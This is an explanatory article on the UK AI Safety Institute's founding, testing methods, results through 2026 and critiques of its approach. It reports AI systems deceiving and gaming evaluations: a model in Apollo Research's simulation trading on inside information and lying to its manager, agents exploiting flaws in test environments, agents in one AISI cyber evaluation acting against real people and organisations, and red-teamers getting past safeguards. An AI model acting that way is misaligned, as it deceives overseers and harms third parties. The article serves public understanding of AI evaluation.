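# The founding documents of the UK AI Safety Institute and its approach to evaluations

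## What was the AI Safety Institute set up to do?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests the most capable AI systems, often before their developers release them, and studies the risks they may pose. Rishi Sunak's government launched it on 2 November 2023, and it has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Two documents from its first hundred days set out its role. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), or "the overview", covers its mission, functions and funding. "AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations", or "the approach paper", which AISI published on 9 February 2024, describes how it would run the tests.

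### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different brief. Ministers put £100 million into the taskforce in April 2023. (Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge volumes of data and usable for many tasks.) The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about adopting AI. The money would go into infrastructure and public-service procurement, the first pilots in public services would start within six months, and the country would gain its own "sovereign" capabilities. Safety was part of the plan, largely because businesses and the public would not use systems they did not trust.

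The team's emphasis shifted over the summer. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became chair in June. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said they had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate those risks from within government. When Hogarth arrived, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher.

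Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023 in a speech at the Royal Society. The following week, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. On 2 November, the summit's second day, the science secretary Michelle Donelan presented the overview to Parliament as a Command Paper, the form ministers use for major statements of policy. The Taskforce became AISI the same day. Online copies of the overview are dated 17 January 2024, but the paper's publication page, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists only one change, the addition of a web version.

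### A mission about surprise

AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unforeseen progress in AI. Its task, an unusual one for a public body, was to find out what a new model can do, early enough for somebody to respond. In the overview, the department described evaluations as an "early warning system" for some of the most worrying risks. It left decisions about release with the developers, so AISI did not have a licensing authority's power to decide whether a product may go on sale. The mission therefore depends on ministers, regulators and companies acting on AISI's warnings, and AISI has no authority over them.

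The UK government's press release from the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, uses "prevent" where the Command Paper uses "minimise". The difference matters a little because no testing body could promise to prevent surprise altogether. The press release also named a first task, which was to set up systems for testing, before launch, the powerful models the government expected in 2024, including open-source ones.

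In the overview, the department argued that the state should do this work itself because developers did their own safety research to no common standard of quality or consistency. Most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that had built them, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which, according to the department, only governments can draw on. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that such tests could have legal ramifications for private actors, but did not name the laws.

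The national security argument is the strongest of these reasons for giving the work to a government. A private auditor with good access could, in principle, apply a common standard and check the companies' results. At least one outside group, the non-profit ARC Evals, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their systems before release, as the Frontier AI Taskforce reported in September. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, therefore overstated when he told the Royal Society that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. A week later, the department wrote more carefully that "only a small number" of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems.

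The department's other reason for setting up AISI was that governments cannot make good policy for a technology they do not understand. Sunak gave the same reason why the UK would not "rush to regulate". On this view, AISI comes before regulation and supplies the knowledge for it.

### The three functions

The department gave AISI three functions to begin with, and expected to adjust them as the field moved.

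AISI's first function was to develop and run evaluations. The overview defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass mark. AISI would examine what a model could do for a malicious user, what harm it might do to society, how well the developer's safeguards against misuse held, and whether people might lose control of the model. The department's examples include help with cybercrime, biased reasoning, and a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Some of this work could only happen after release, because harm to society shows up in usage data and incident reports. AISI would also help other evaluators work towards shared standards and good practice.

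All of the institute's work depends on access to the models. The department acknowledged this, and in November 2023 it had only a pledge from the leading companies to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. The government would "seek" the same for the institute.

Nor did the department think that testing would be enough. Evaluations might have fundamental limits, and governing AI takes more than assessing its risks. AISI was therefore to do foundational research as well, and the overview has a list of projects it might pursue:

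- tools for governance, such as secure ways to fine-tune a model (to train it further) on sensitive data, techniques for finding bias in training data, and methods for checking that a system complies with UK or foreign rules
- better evaluations, including work on what a given test result can actually support and on the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate what a system can do
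- safer systems, for instance by studying capabilities that emerge unexpectedly, weakening the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create, or finding ways to release open-source models responsibly.

AISI was meant to focus on research that universities and companies could not or did not pursue. To do that, it needs enough knowledge of the field to see the gaps, as well as researchers and computing power that the companies also want.

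The remaining function was information exchange. Developers know much about their models that governments, academics and the public do not, and in 2023 they had no clear channel for telling government. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also made it hard for them to share information with each other. The department thought AISI could act as a "trusted intermediary", taking in sensitive information and passing on what others needed. It suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities, and another for companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety. It also suggested an international panel of experts to help with risk assessment and red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers. Cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety have well-established processes of this kind.

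One part of this work was already under way, a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead the writing, and AISI would house the secretariat. The report would bring together existing research and make no policy recommendations.

The information-sharing channels between AISI and everyone else were to be voluntary, so this function depends on trust. A company will presumably stop sharing information if it expects that information to reach a competitor.

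The department meant the three functions to support each other. Evaluations, which require access to the models, produce findings about particular models. Information exchange carries those findings to ministers, regulators, other countries where the models will be in use, and the Central AI Risk Function, a unit in the science department that monitored AI risks. It also brings back reports of harm and data on usage, which help evaluators decide what to test. Research improves the tests. For example, if a model does badly on a test of hacking skill, it takes research into the evaluation-capability gap to establish whether the model lacks the skill or the testers failed to bring it out. An engineer on secondment from the developer, an arrangement the department hoped for, might be able to help.

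### People, computers and money

The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's external advisory board, whose members included Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, now advised AISI. The government had yet to appoint a chief executive.

The team measured its strength in combined years of experience with frontier AI. It had just over 50 years in early September 2023 and 150 by the end of October, according to the Taskforce's second progress report (Hogarth, 2023). *AI Safety Institute*, the third report (Hogarth, 2024), put the figure at 168 in January 2024 and the number of technical researchers at 23. Years of experience are an odd measure because they don't show what the team has produced, but the hiring was clearly quick by civil service standards.

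Testing and research also need large numbers of specialised processors, or "compute". AISI received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a public network of supercomputers that the UK government priced at £300 million. The network was to include Isambard-AI in Bristol, and researchers would also be able to use Dawn, a new machine in Cambridge.

In the overview, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed that much. The overview doesn't state the annual sum, and the condition means that a later government could cut the budget without breaking the promise. The £100 million that Sunak cited in October was the initial investment in the Taskforce, not a yearly figure. The AI Security Institute now reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical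 staff.

Two of the Taskforce's jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, stayed in the science department as policy functions rather than moving to AISI, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* for the magazine *Civil Service World*. In April those jobs had been most of the Taskforce's purpose. AISI therefore did not have to promote the technology it was testing, but its parent department still did, and presented safety as a way to "pave the way for increased adoption".

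### Safety, security and "advanced AI"

The institute's scope included both AI safety and AI security. The department offered working definitions and admitted that people disagree about several of the terms. In the overview, AI safety means understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect one person or the whole world, and may be physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security is much narrower and means protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or to leak information about them.

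By these definitions, using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack is a safety problem, while stealing the chatbot's underlying model is a security problem. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute, but much of the research it lists today would have counted as safety in 2023, including work on cyber misuse, alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and AI's influence on people's views.

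The department called "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" contested terms and used both for the cutting edge of the technology. It set AISI's scope to include highly capable general-purpose models, as well as narrow systems, built for one specific task, that have a high potential for harm. It gave no technical threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, and said it would work on clearer definitions before responding to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper. A loose definition suits a body that has to keep up with changing technology, but it would suit a regulator less well because companies need to know whether a rule applies to them.

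### The mission and the institute's home since then

The mission no longer includes the word "surprise". According to its GOV.UK page, the AI Security Institute now exists to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It conducts research, and it develops and tests mitigations, meaning measures that reduce those risks. The mission is still to understand AI rather than approve it, but the new wording specifies that the work is for governments and includes reducing risks as well as studying them.

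The rewording came before the institute changed departments, since the new wording already appears in an older copy of the AI Security Institute's *About us* page. AISI had been a directorate of the science department, not a separate public body. On 21 July 2026 Baroness Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced on behalf of the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that the changes would take practical effect that day "where possible", so 21 July is the best date for the move. The science department's other functions went to several ministries, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

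AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together No. 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* also places a new AI Taskforce there. This Taskforce is separate from the 2023 one and covers the government's overall AI strategy, economic growth and the use of AI in public services. That makes it closer to the original plan of April 2023 than to the institute that came out of it. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer until September, is now both Vice-Chair of the institute and Security Advisor to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Hogarth is still AISI's chair.

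## How did the institute say it would test AI systems?

In its November 2023 overview, the science department listed what AISI would look for in a model but wrote little about method. AISI described its method the following February, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). By then the definition of an evaluation had changed slightly, from an assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties to an assessment of its capabilities. Capabilities are easier to test. A tester can find out whether a model can write a convincing lie by asking for one, but has to watch what the model does unprompted to find out whether it tends to lie.

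### The four techniques

AISI named four techniques and did not rule out others. The simplest is the automated capability assessment, a set of questions on a safety-relevant subject such as microbiology. Every model gets the same questions, so AISI can compare models with one another and over time. AISI described these tests as potentially "broad but shallow". A high score shows that a model can answer questions on a subject correctly, but not that anyone could use its answers to do harm.

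AISI planned to use the scores to direct its red-teaming. If a model does well on chemistry questions, for example, chemists can spend time with it, find out what else it can do and try to break its safeguards. They can also follow up on odd answers, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions. A red team can prove that a safeguard is breakable by breaking it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because another team with more time or a better idea might succeed.

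In human uplift evaluations, AISI compares what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with existing tools, such as a search engine. This measures how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, which neither of the previous two techniques measures. It is probably the most informative of the four techniques for misuse, but it is slow because it requires volunteers, a comparison group and a task that resembles the harmful one without being dangerous itself. The result also depends on the volunteers' expertise, since a model that helps a novice a great deal may add little for a professional.

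The remaining technique tests AI agents, without a human user. An agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. AISI wanted to test agents because a system that acts in the world has more opportunity to do harm. These tests can show whether a model can complete a whole task, which is much harder than answering questions about its parts. But an agent's performance depends partly on its "scaffold", the software that connects the model to its tools, so a failure may be the testers' fault. An agent that succeeds in a simulation also may not succeed on a real network with people guarding it.

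### What AISI would test for

Both documents have four areas of testing. They overlap a good deal, but the later list is narrower.

| Overview, November 2023 | Approach paper, February 2024 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, weapons acquisition | Misuse: chemical and biological capabilities, and cyber offence | Disinformation is gone, and persuasion comes under autonomous systems |
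| Societal impacts: psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, democracy, discrimination | Societal impacts: how AI affects the people who interact with it, and what they use it for | A general description replaces the list of harms |
| System safety and security: limits of safeguards, insecure model weights, possible mitigations | Safeguards: how well safety components withstand attempts to get round them | The security of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is gone |
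| Loss of control: deception, self-replication, adapting to human intervention, building more powerful systems | Autonomous systems: deception and persuasion, self-replication, building more capable models | Adapting to human intervention is gone |

The most important change concerns misuse. The overview from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed a broad range of things a malicious user might want help with. AISI narrowed this to two workstreams because it said these risks could cause significant, large-scale harm. They are also the areas where a government's secret knowledge is most useful.

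AISI said it had chosen risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had the expertise in-house or could find a partner who did. Because the choice depended partly on expertise, a risk's absence from the list does not show that AISI thought it minor. AISI intended to build the capacity to work on other risks. Societal impacts remained on the agenda, with the work led by Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, whose team included behavioural and social scientists.

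### Choosing the models

AISI said it could not test every released model. It chose models by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used to train it and how accessible it would be. Both openly released models and those behind access controls were eligible.

These criteria are sensible starting points because they can be estimated before testing begins. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a dangerous capability matters more if anyone can download the model. But compute is only a rough guide. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute, and a narrow biology model, which AISI counted as within its scope, could be dangerous without being especially large. AISI called its criteria proxies and hoped to replace them with more rigorous estimates.

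### The early studies

Much of the approach paper describes work from 2023, some of which AISI and its partners had shown at the Bletchley summit. AISI said the demonstrations there were meant to give policymakers and others an idea of the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research". The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of interest for how AISI tested them.

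In one in-house study, AISI's researchers tested a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI took this as a sign that future models would probably be much more capable in such fields, and it was right. But it didn't give a human score for comparison, so readers can't tell whether 60% was good by a biologist's standards.

The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem in the cyber study. AISI worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to find out whether language models make cyberattacks easier for novices. The firm's experts divided an attack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and extracting data, and scored the models on each against expert performance. They concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks where a model could make a novice faster or more capable. But the scores rested on the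 experts' judgement, and nobody measured how people did without a model, so the study did not measure uplift, which is the difference between performance with and without one.

In other work, AISI compared models with web search. The two often gave users similar information, though models were sometimes quicker. In some cases, a model could also coach the user and help when something went wrong, which a search engine cannot. But models were frequently wrong, and AISI thought they might make a novice less capable. It published no figures for this comparison.

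The work on societal impacts was about bias. AISI first repeated a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, using newer models and a wider range of them. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. AISI then designed its own test, in which researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as a friend giving career advice. They wanted to see whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations.

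In the example AISI published, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74% of the time. The test is well designed because it changes the family's wealth while keeping the teenager's interests the same, and because careers differ in pay, so the bias could plausibly affect earnings. But this is one example from one model, and AISI did not report how large the effect was across all the profiles.

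Outside groups supplied the demonstrations of AI agents. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, had an agent attempt a phishing scam against a student volunteer. The agent made a plan and researched its target, but could not complete all the later steps. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave a language model a simulated job managing a fictional company's share portfolio. The model had information that insider trading was illegal. It then received messages warning that the company might go bankrupt, along with a colleague's tip about an unannounced merger. It acted on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information.

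Apollo's result concerns a tendency rather than a capability, because nobody had told the model to break the law or lie about it. AISI stressed that the result came from a single example and did not show how often a model would behave this way in real use. Other demonstrations suggested that the safeguards of the time were weak and that people could not yet rely on one AI system to supervise another.

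### The first published results

AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024. It had tested five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour (AISI, 2024).

AISI tested cyber skills with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. It used 83 puzzles for high-school students and 12 for university students. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones. Both sets were public, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. AISI therefore added 10 private puzzles by experts. The models did about as well on those, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

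The chemistry and biology test had over 600 private questions and, this time, a human baseline. Experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. AISI used another language model to mark the answers, and it almost never accepted an answer that human graders had called wrong. Its marks matched theirs less closely on which answers were partly right.

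AISI sorted its agent tasks, mostly in software engineering, by how long they would take a human expert. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a person less than an hour. No model finished any of the long tasks, which could take a person more than four hours. The models often planned well at the start and then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes. AISI also tested models' safeguards and found that basic attacks could defeat them in every model tested.

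These tests were a clear improvement on the summit work, but they covered only part of AISI's approach. The institute had begun with the tests that are quickest to run. It had no results yet on societal impacts or on human uplift, for which its randomised trials were still running. Because the models were already public, the tests could provide a baseline but could not warn of risks before release.

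### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note that AISI (2024) later added to a progress report. In a press release that day, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, the chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

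He was only partly right. The department had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in AISI's first list of things to test. One of the three case studies in the approach paper is about bias, and AISI invented a new test for it. By the overview's definitions, most of AISI's work came under safety rather than security.

Hogarth's claim more fairly describes where most of the effort went. Chemical, biological and cyber risks were AISI's only misuse workstreams by February 2024. In the approach paper, AISI was already planning to move from bias towards AI's psychological effects and its influence on what people believe, and the May 2024 results did not cover bias. So the government seems to have ruled out work that AISI was already moving away from. AISI has continued its research on society, largely under the heading "Human Influence". The posts listed on its blog up to October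 2026 include studies of persuasion, flattery by chatbots, and voters' use of AI, but no title mentions bias.

### What AISI's tests find now

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of testing on more than 30 systems. AISI was still using all four of its original techniques. It had added long written tasks, such as producing a full laboratory protocol, and studies of how AI affects its users, including trials that measure emotional dependence.

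The scores had risen steeply:

| Type of task | Early success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

The self-replication tasks are much easier than actual self-replication, and AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Models had roughly matched PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology in May 2024, and had since surpassed them. Some safeguards had improved. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get around one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

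By now AISI also had the uplift result that the Trail of Bits study could not provide. AISI had asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol in virology. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which is strong evidence that models add something to web search. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but AISI reported that novices with a language model could also succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory.

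The cyber results in the Trends Report are already out of date. At the end of 2025, models still struggled with "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a whole simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed AISI's other range.

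AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model can reliably complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February the estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend too. The measure is close to its limit, since only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the best models solve nearly all of them. AISI has to cap how much text a model can process on each task because it could not calculate a figure otherwise.

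In July 2026, AISI estimated that openly available models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. This is relevant to AISI's accessibility criterion because a developer cannot withdraw or repair a model once people have downloaded it.

Agent tests have become harder to interpret and riskier to run. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in 2026 attempted it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test environment instead of solving the task, so a success may not show that the model can do the task. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI paused its highest-risk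 cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The latest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

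AISI noted in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation also had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That error is unlikely to explain why models went from total failure to total success within a few releases. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the simulation to remain unsolved for much longer. That is awkward for a body founded to minimise surprise, though AISI had at least tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

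## Why did the institute decline to call any system safe?

AISI will report that a model broke into a simulated network, but from the start it has declined to report that any model is safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the overview that the evaluations were not meant to designate any AI system as "safe", and that AISI would not be responsible for release decisions. According to the definitions at the end, an evaluation has no pass mark and sets no conditions for deployment.

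AISI repeated this in more legal language in its approach paper three months later. It described its evaluations as "preliminary in nature" and not comprehensive. Developers would get feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", wording that suppliers use in contracts so customers can't hold them to what they say. AISI also called itself a "secondary check" and a "supplementary layer of oversight", which leaves developers with the main responsibility for checking their models.

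### Four reasons, and whether they will last

Neither document sets out the reasons as a list, but four are fairly clear from the two together.

One reason is that tests can miss part of what a model can do. AISI explained this most fully in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Users can get more out of a model by wording their requests differently, training it further or connecting it to other software, and evaluators can't foresee every method. AISI tried these methods itself, but thought it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined person could. MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) that AISI also thought cheap tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models, and so distort decisions about release.

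This reason is scientific, and it gets weaker as testing improves. It probably won't disappear, because people keep inventing tools and techniques after a model's release, and these change the upper limit of what the model can do, which AISI is trying to measure.

AISI also tests for only some risks, partly because the science is limited and partly because it has to choose where to use limited resources. A model that is useless to hackers and bioterrorists could still give dangerous medical advice, and AISI's misuse tests would not reveal it. More staff and tests would narrow the gap, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for any set of tests to cover.

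The lack of agreed standards is the reason most likely to stop applying. In February 2024, AISI said that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Without a standard, a certificate means little because another tester could use a different method and reach a different answer.

Some progress came in July 2026, when NAAIMES, the network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The guidance covers tests that software can mark automatically. It leaves out AISI's other three techniques (red-teaming, agent tests and human uplift studies) and the interpretation of results. Evaluators therefore have shared advice on how to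 run the simplest tests, but not on what a score implies about safety, and a certifier would need both. In February 2026, AISI also reported that the field had not settled on how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

The remaining reason is that the government wanted the company releasing a model to stay responsible for that decision. The department called safety a "shared responsibility", but it meant mainly the firms that develop and deploy AI, and it gave AISI the role of an outside evaluator. Better tests would not change this, because even a perfect test would not determine who should be responsible. A practical argument for the arrangement, which neither document makes, is that if AISI declared a model safe and the model then caused serious harm, its developer could point to the government's approval.

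The *Early lessons* post differs slightly from the founding documents in suggesting that certification might be possible later, because it describes the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification. But certification also requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI had begun to identify "capability thresholds", levels of ability that should trigger action to reduce risk, and thought governments had a significant role in this. Testers can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but deciding where to set it is partly a political question.

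### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

Like a failed red-teaming attempt, a test that finds no dangerous capability is weak evidence that a model is safe. A test can show that a model has a capability, but when it finds none, the testers may only have missed the right approach.

A model can pass hundreds of tests and still fail thousands of times in wide use. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer from a model, and its safeguards hold every time. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from AISI.) If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If people made a million such attempts, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit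 to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it only covers attempts like those the testers made. Attackers look for a method that works rather than choosing one at random, and once they find it, they can use it repeatedly and share it.

The same calculation applies when a model fails at a task. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI generally gave each model ten tries at each task. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. AISI's overall findings are much firmer because they draw on many tasks, but ten failures on one important task are weak evidence that a model can't do it.

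A negative result can stop being reassuring within weeks, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, since the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came first. A month later, a newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The newer version may simply have been better, so its success doesn't prove that the April version had a hidden ability.

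Missed capabilities are a particular problem for AISI's testing plan. AISI's October 2024 post describes three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests come first, and a worrying or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of more manual testing. If that also raises concerns, AISI can go on to full red-teaming and perhaps human uplift studies, which take several weeks. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, especially when a release is close, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous capability, the later tests that might have found it may never happen. AISI listed this as an open question.

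Clean results are still useful, because a model that repeatedly fails at easy tasks is unlikely to manage harder ones that depend on the same skills, provided the testers have tried hard to help it. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this kind of "inability" argument about cyberattacks. The template is for part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. So AISI thinks people can argue for a system's safety, and it has helped work out what a good argument would look like, but it declines to give its own verdict.

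### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection

The best-known early criticism of AISI's approach came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. *Safety first?*, which it published on 17 May 2024, drew on conversations with dozens of people working on AI evaluation. It concluded that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do but, for three reasons, cannot establish that AI products are safe for people in real conditions.

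Developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions or by choosing evaluations that make it look good. AISI partly addresses this by writing its own private questions and choosing its own tests.

Models also change, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next. A small alteration to a product can affect its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one model and the public uses another. AISI has not really solved this problem. In October 2024 it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar to the final ones. This would give testers more time, but it would make the tested model more likely to differ from the released one, and AISI acknowledged that it did not know how to define "similar".

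The most fundamental reason is that safety depends on how and where people use a system. Regulators can judge a drug or an aircraft engine because they know roughly what it is for and the conditions it will be used in. A language model might be used in a homework app or a hospital, and evaluators can learn little about its safety in either by testing the model alone.

For *Under the radar?* (2024), the full study behind the post, Ada Lovelace Institute researchers interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society. Some argued that it is impossible to prove the absence of risks in a foundation model, whereas hazards in aviation are specific and easier to identify. The researchers also noted that when testers make a model fail, the result is probably only a lower bound on the risk, since other people may find more sophisticated ways to exploit the same weakness.

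Much of this agrees with AISI's disclaimer. Both institutes thought current tests were immature and incomplete, and neither thought a good result made a system safe. But AISI treated the limits of its tests as a reason to be modest about its findings, while the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the public needed assurance anyway and that AISI was failing to provide it. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in the settings where people use them, backed by new legal powers.

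It's a little unfair to criticise AISI for not providing something it had said it would not provide. The criticism is fairer to make of the government, which had set up a body to test models but had nobody to judge whether most of the resulting products were safe. The argument about settings is very strong for bias or bad medical advice, which depend heavily on who is using the product and why. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can coach a novice is a concern in almost any product that lets the novice ask. AISI had chosen to concentrate on risks like biological weapons, so testing models made more sense for its purposes than for the Ada Lovelace Institute's.

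### Public accountability and secret methods

The overview justified a government testing body partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations". AISI then said in the approach paper that it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only "a select portion" of its results. This is hard to reconcile with public accountability if accountability means the public can check the work.

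There are good reasons to keep evaluations secret. Developers who know the questions can train their models to answer them, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself be useful to someone making one. AISI also handles companies' commercial secrets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which has criticised AISI, suggested that governments keep some tests confidential to prevent gaming. AISI wanted to keep its full methods from the companies too, though it accepted that they needed enough information to trust its findings.

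The case against this approach is that outsiders have to take AISI's word for its results. The department had complained in the overview that nobody outside the AI companies could verify the companies' own evaluations, and the same complaint now applies to AISI. AISI also chooses what to publish, and because it relies on developers for access, it has a reason not to embarrass them. Its record since then is fairly reassuring on this point, although outsiders still cannot tell what it has left out. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed its own testing incident that summer.

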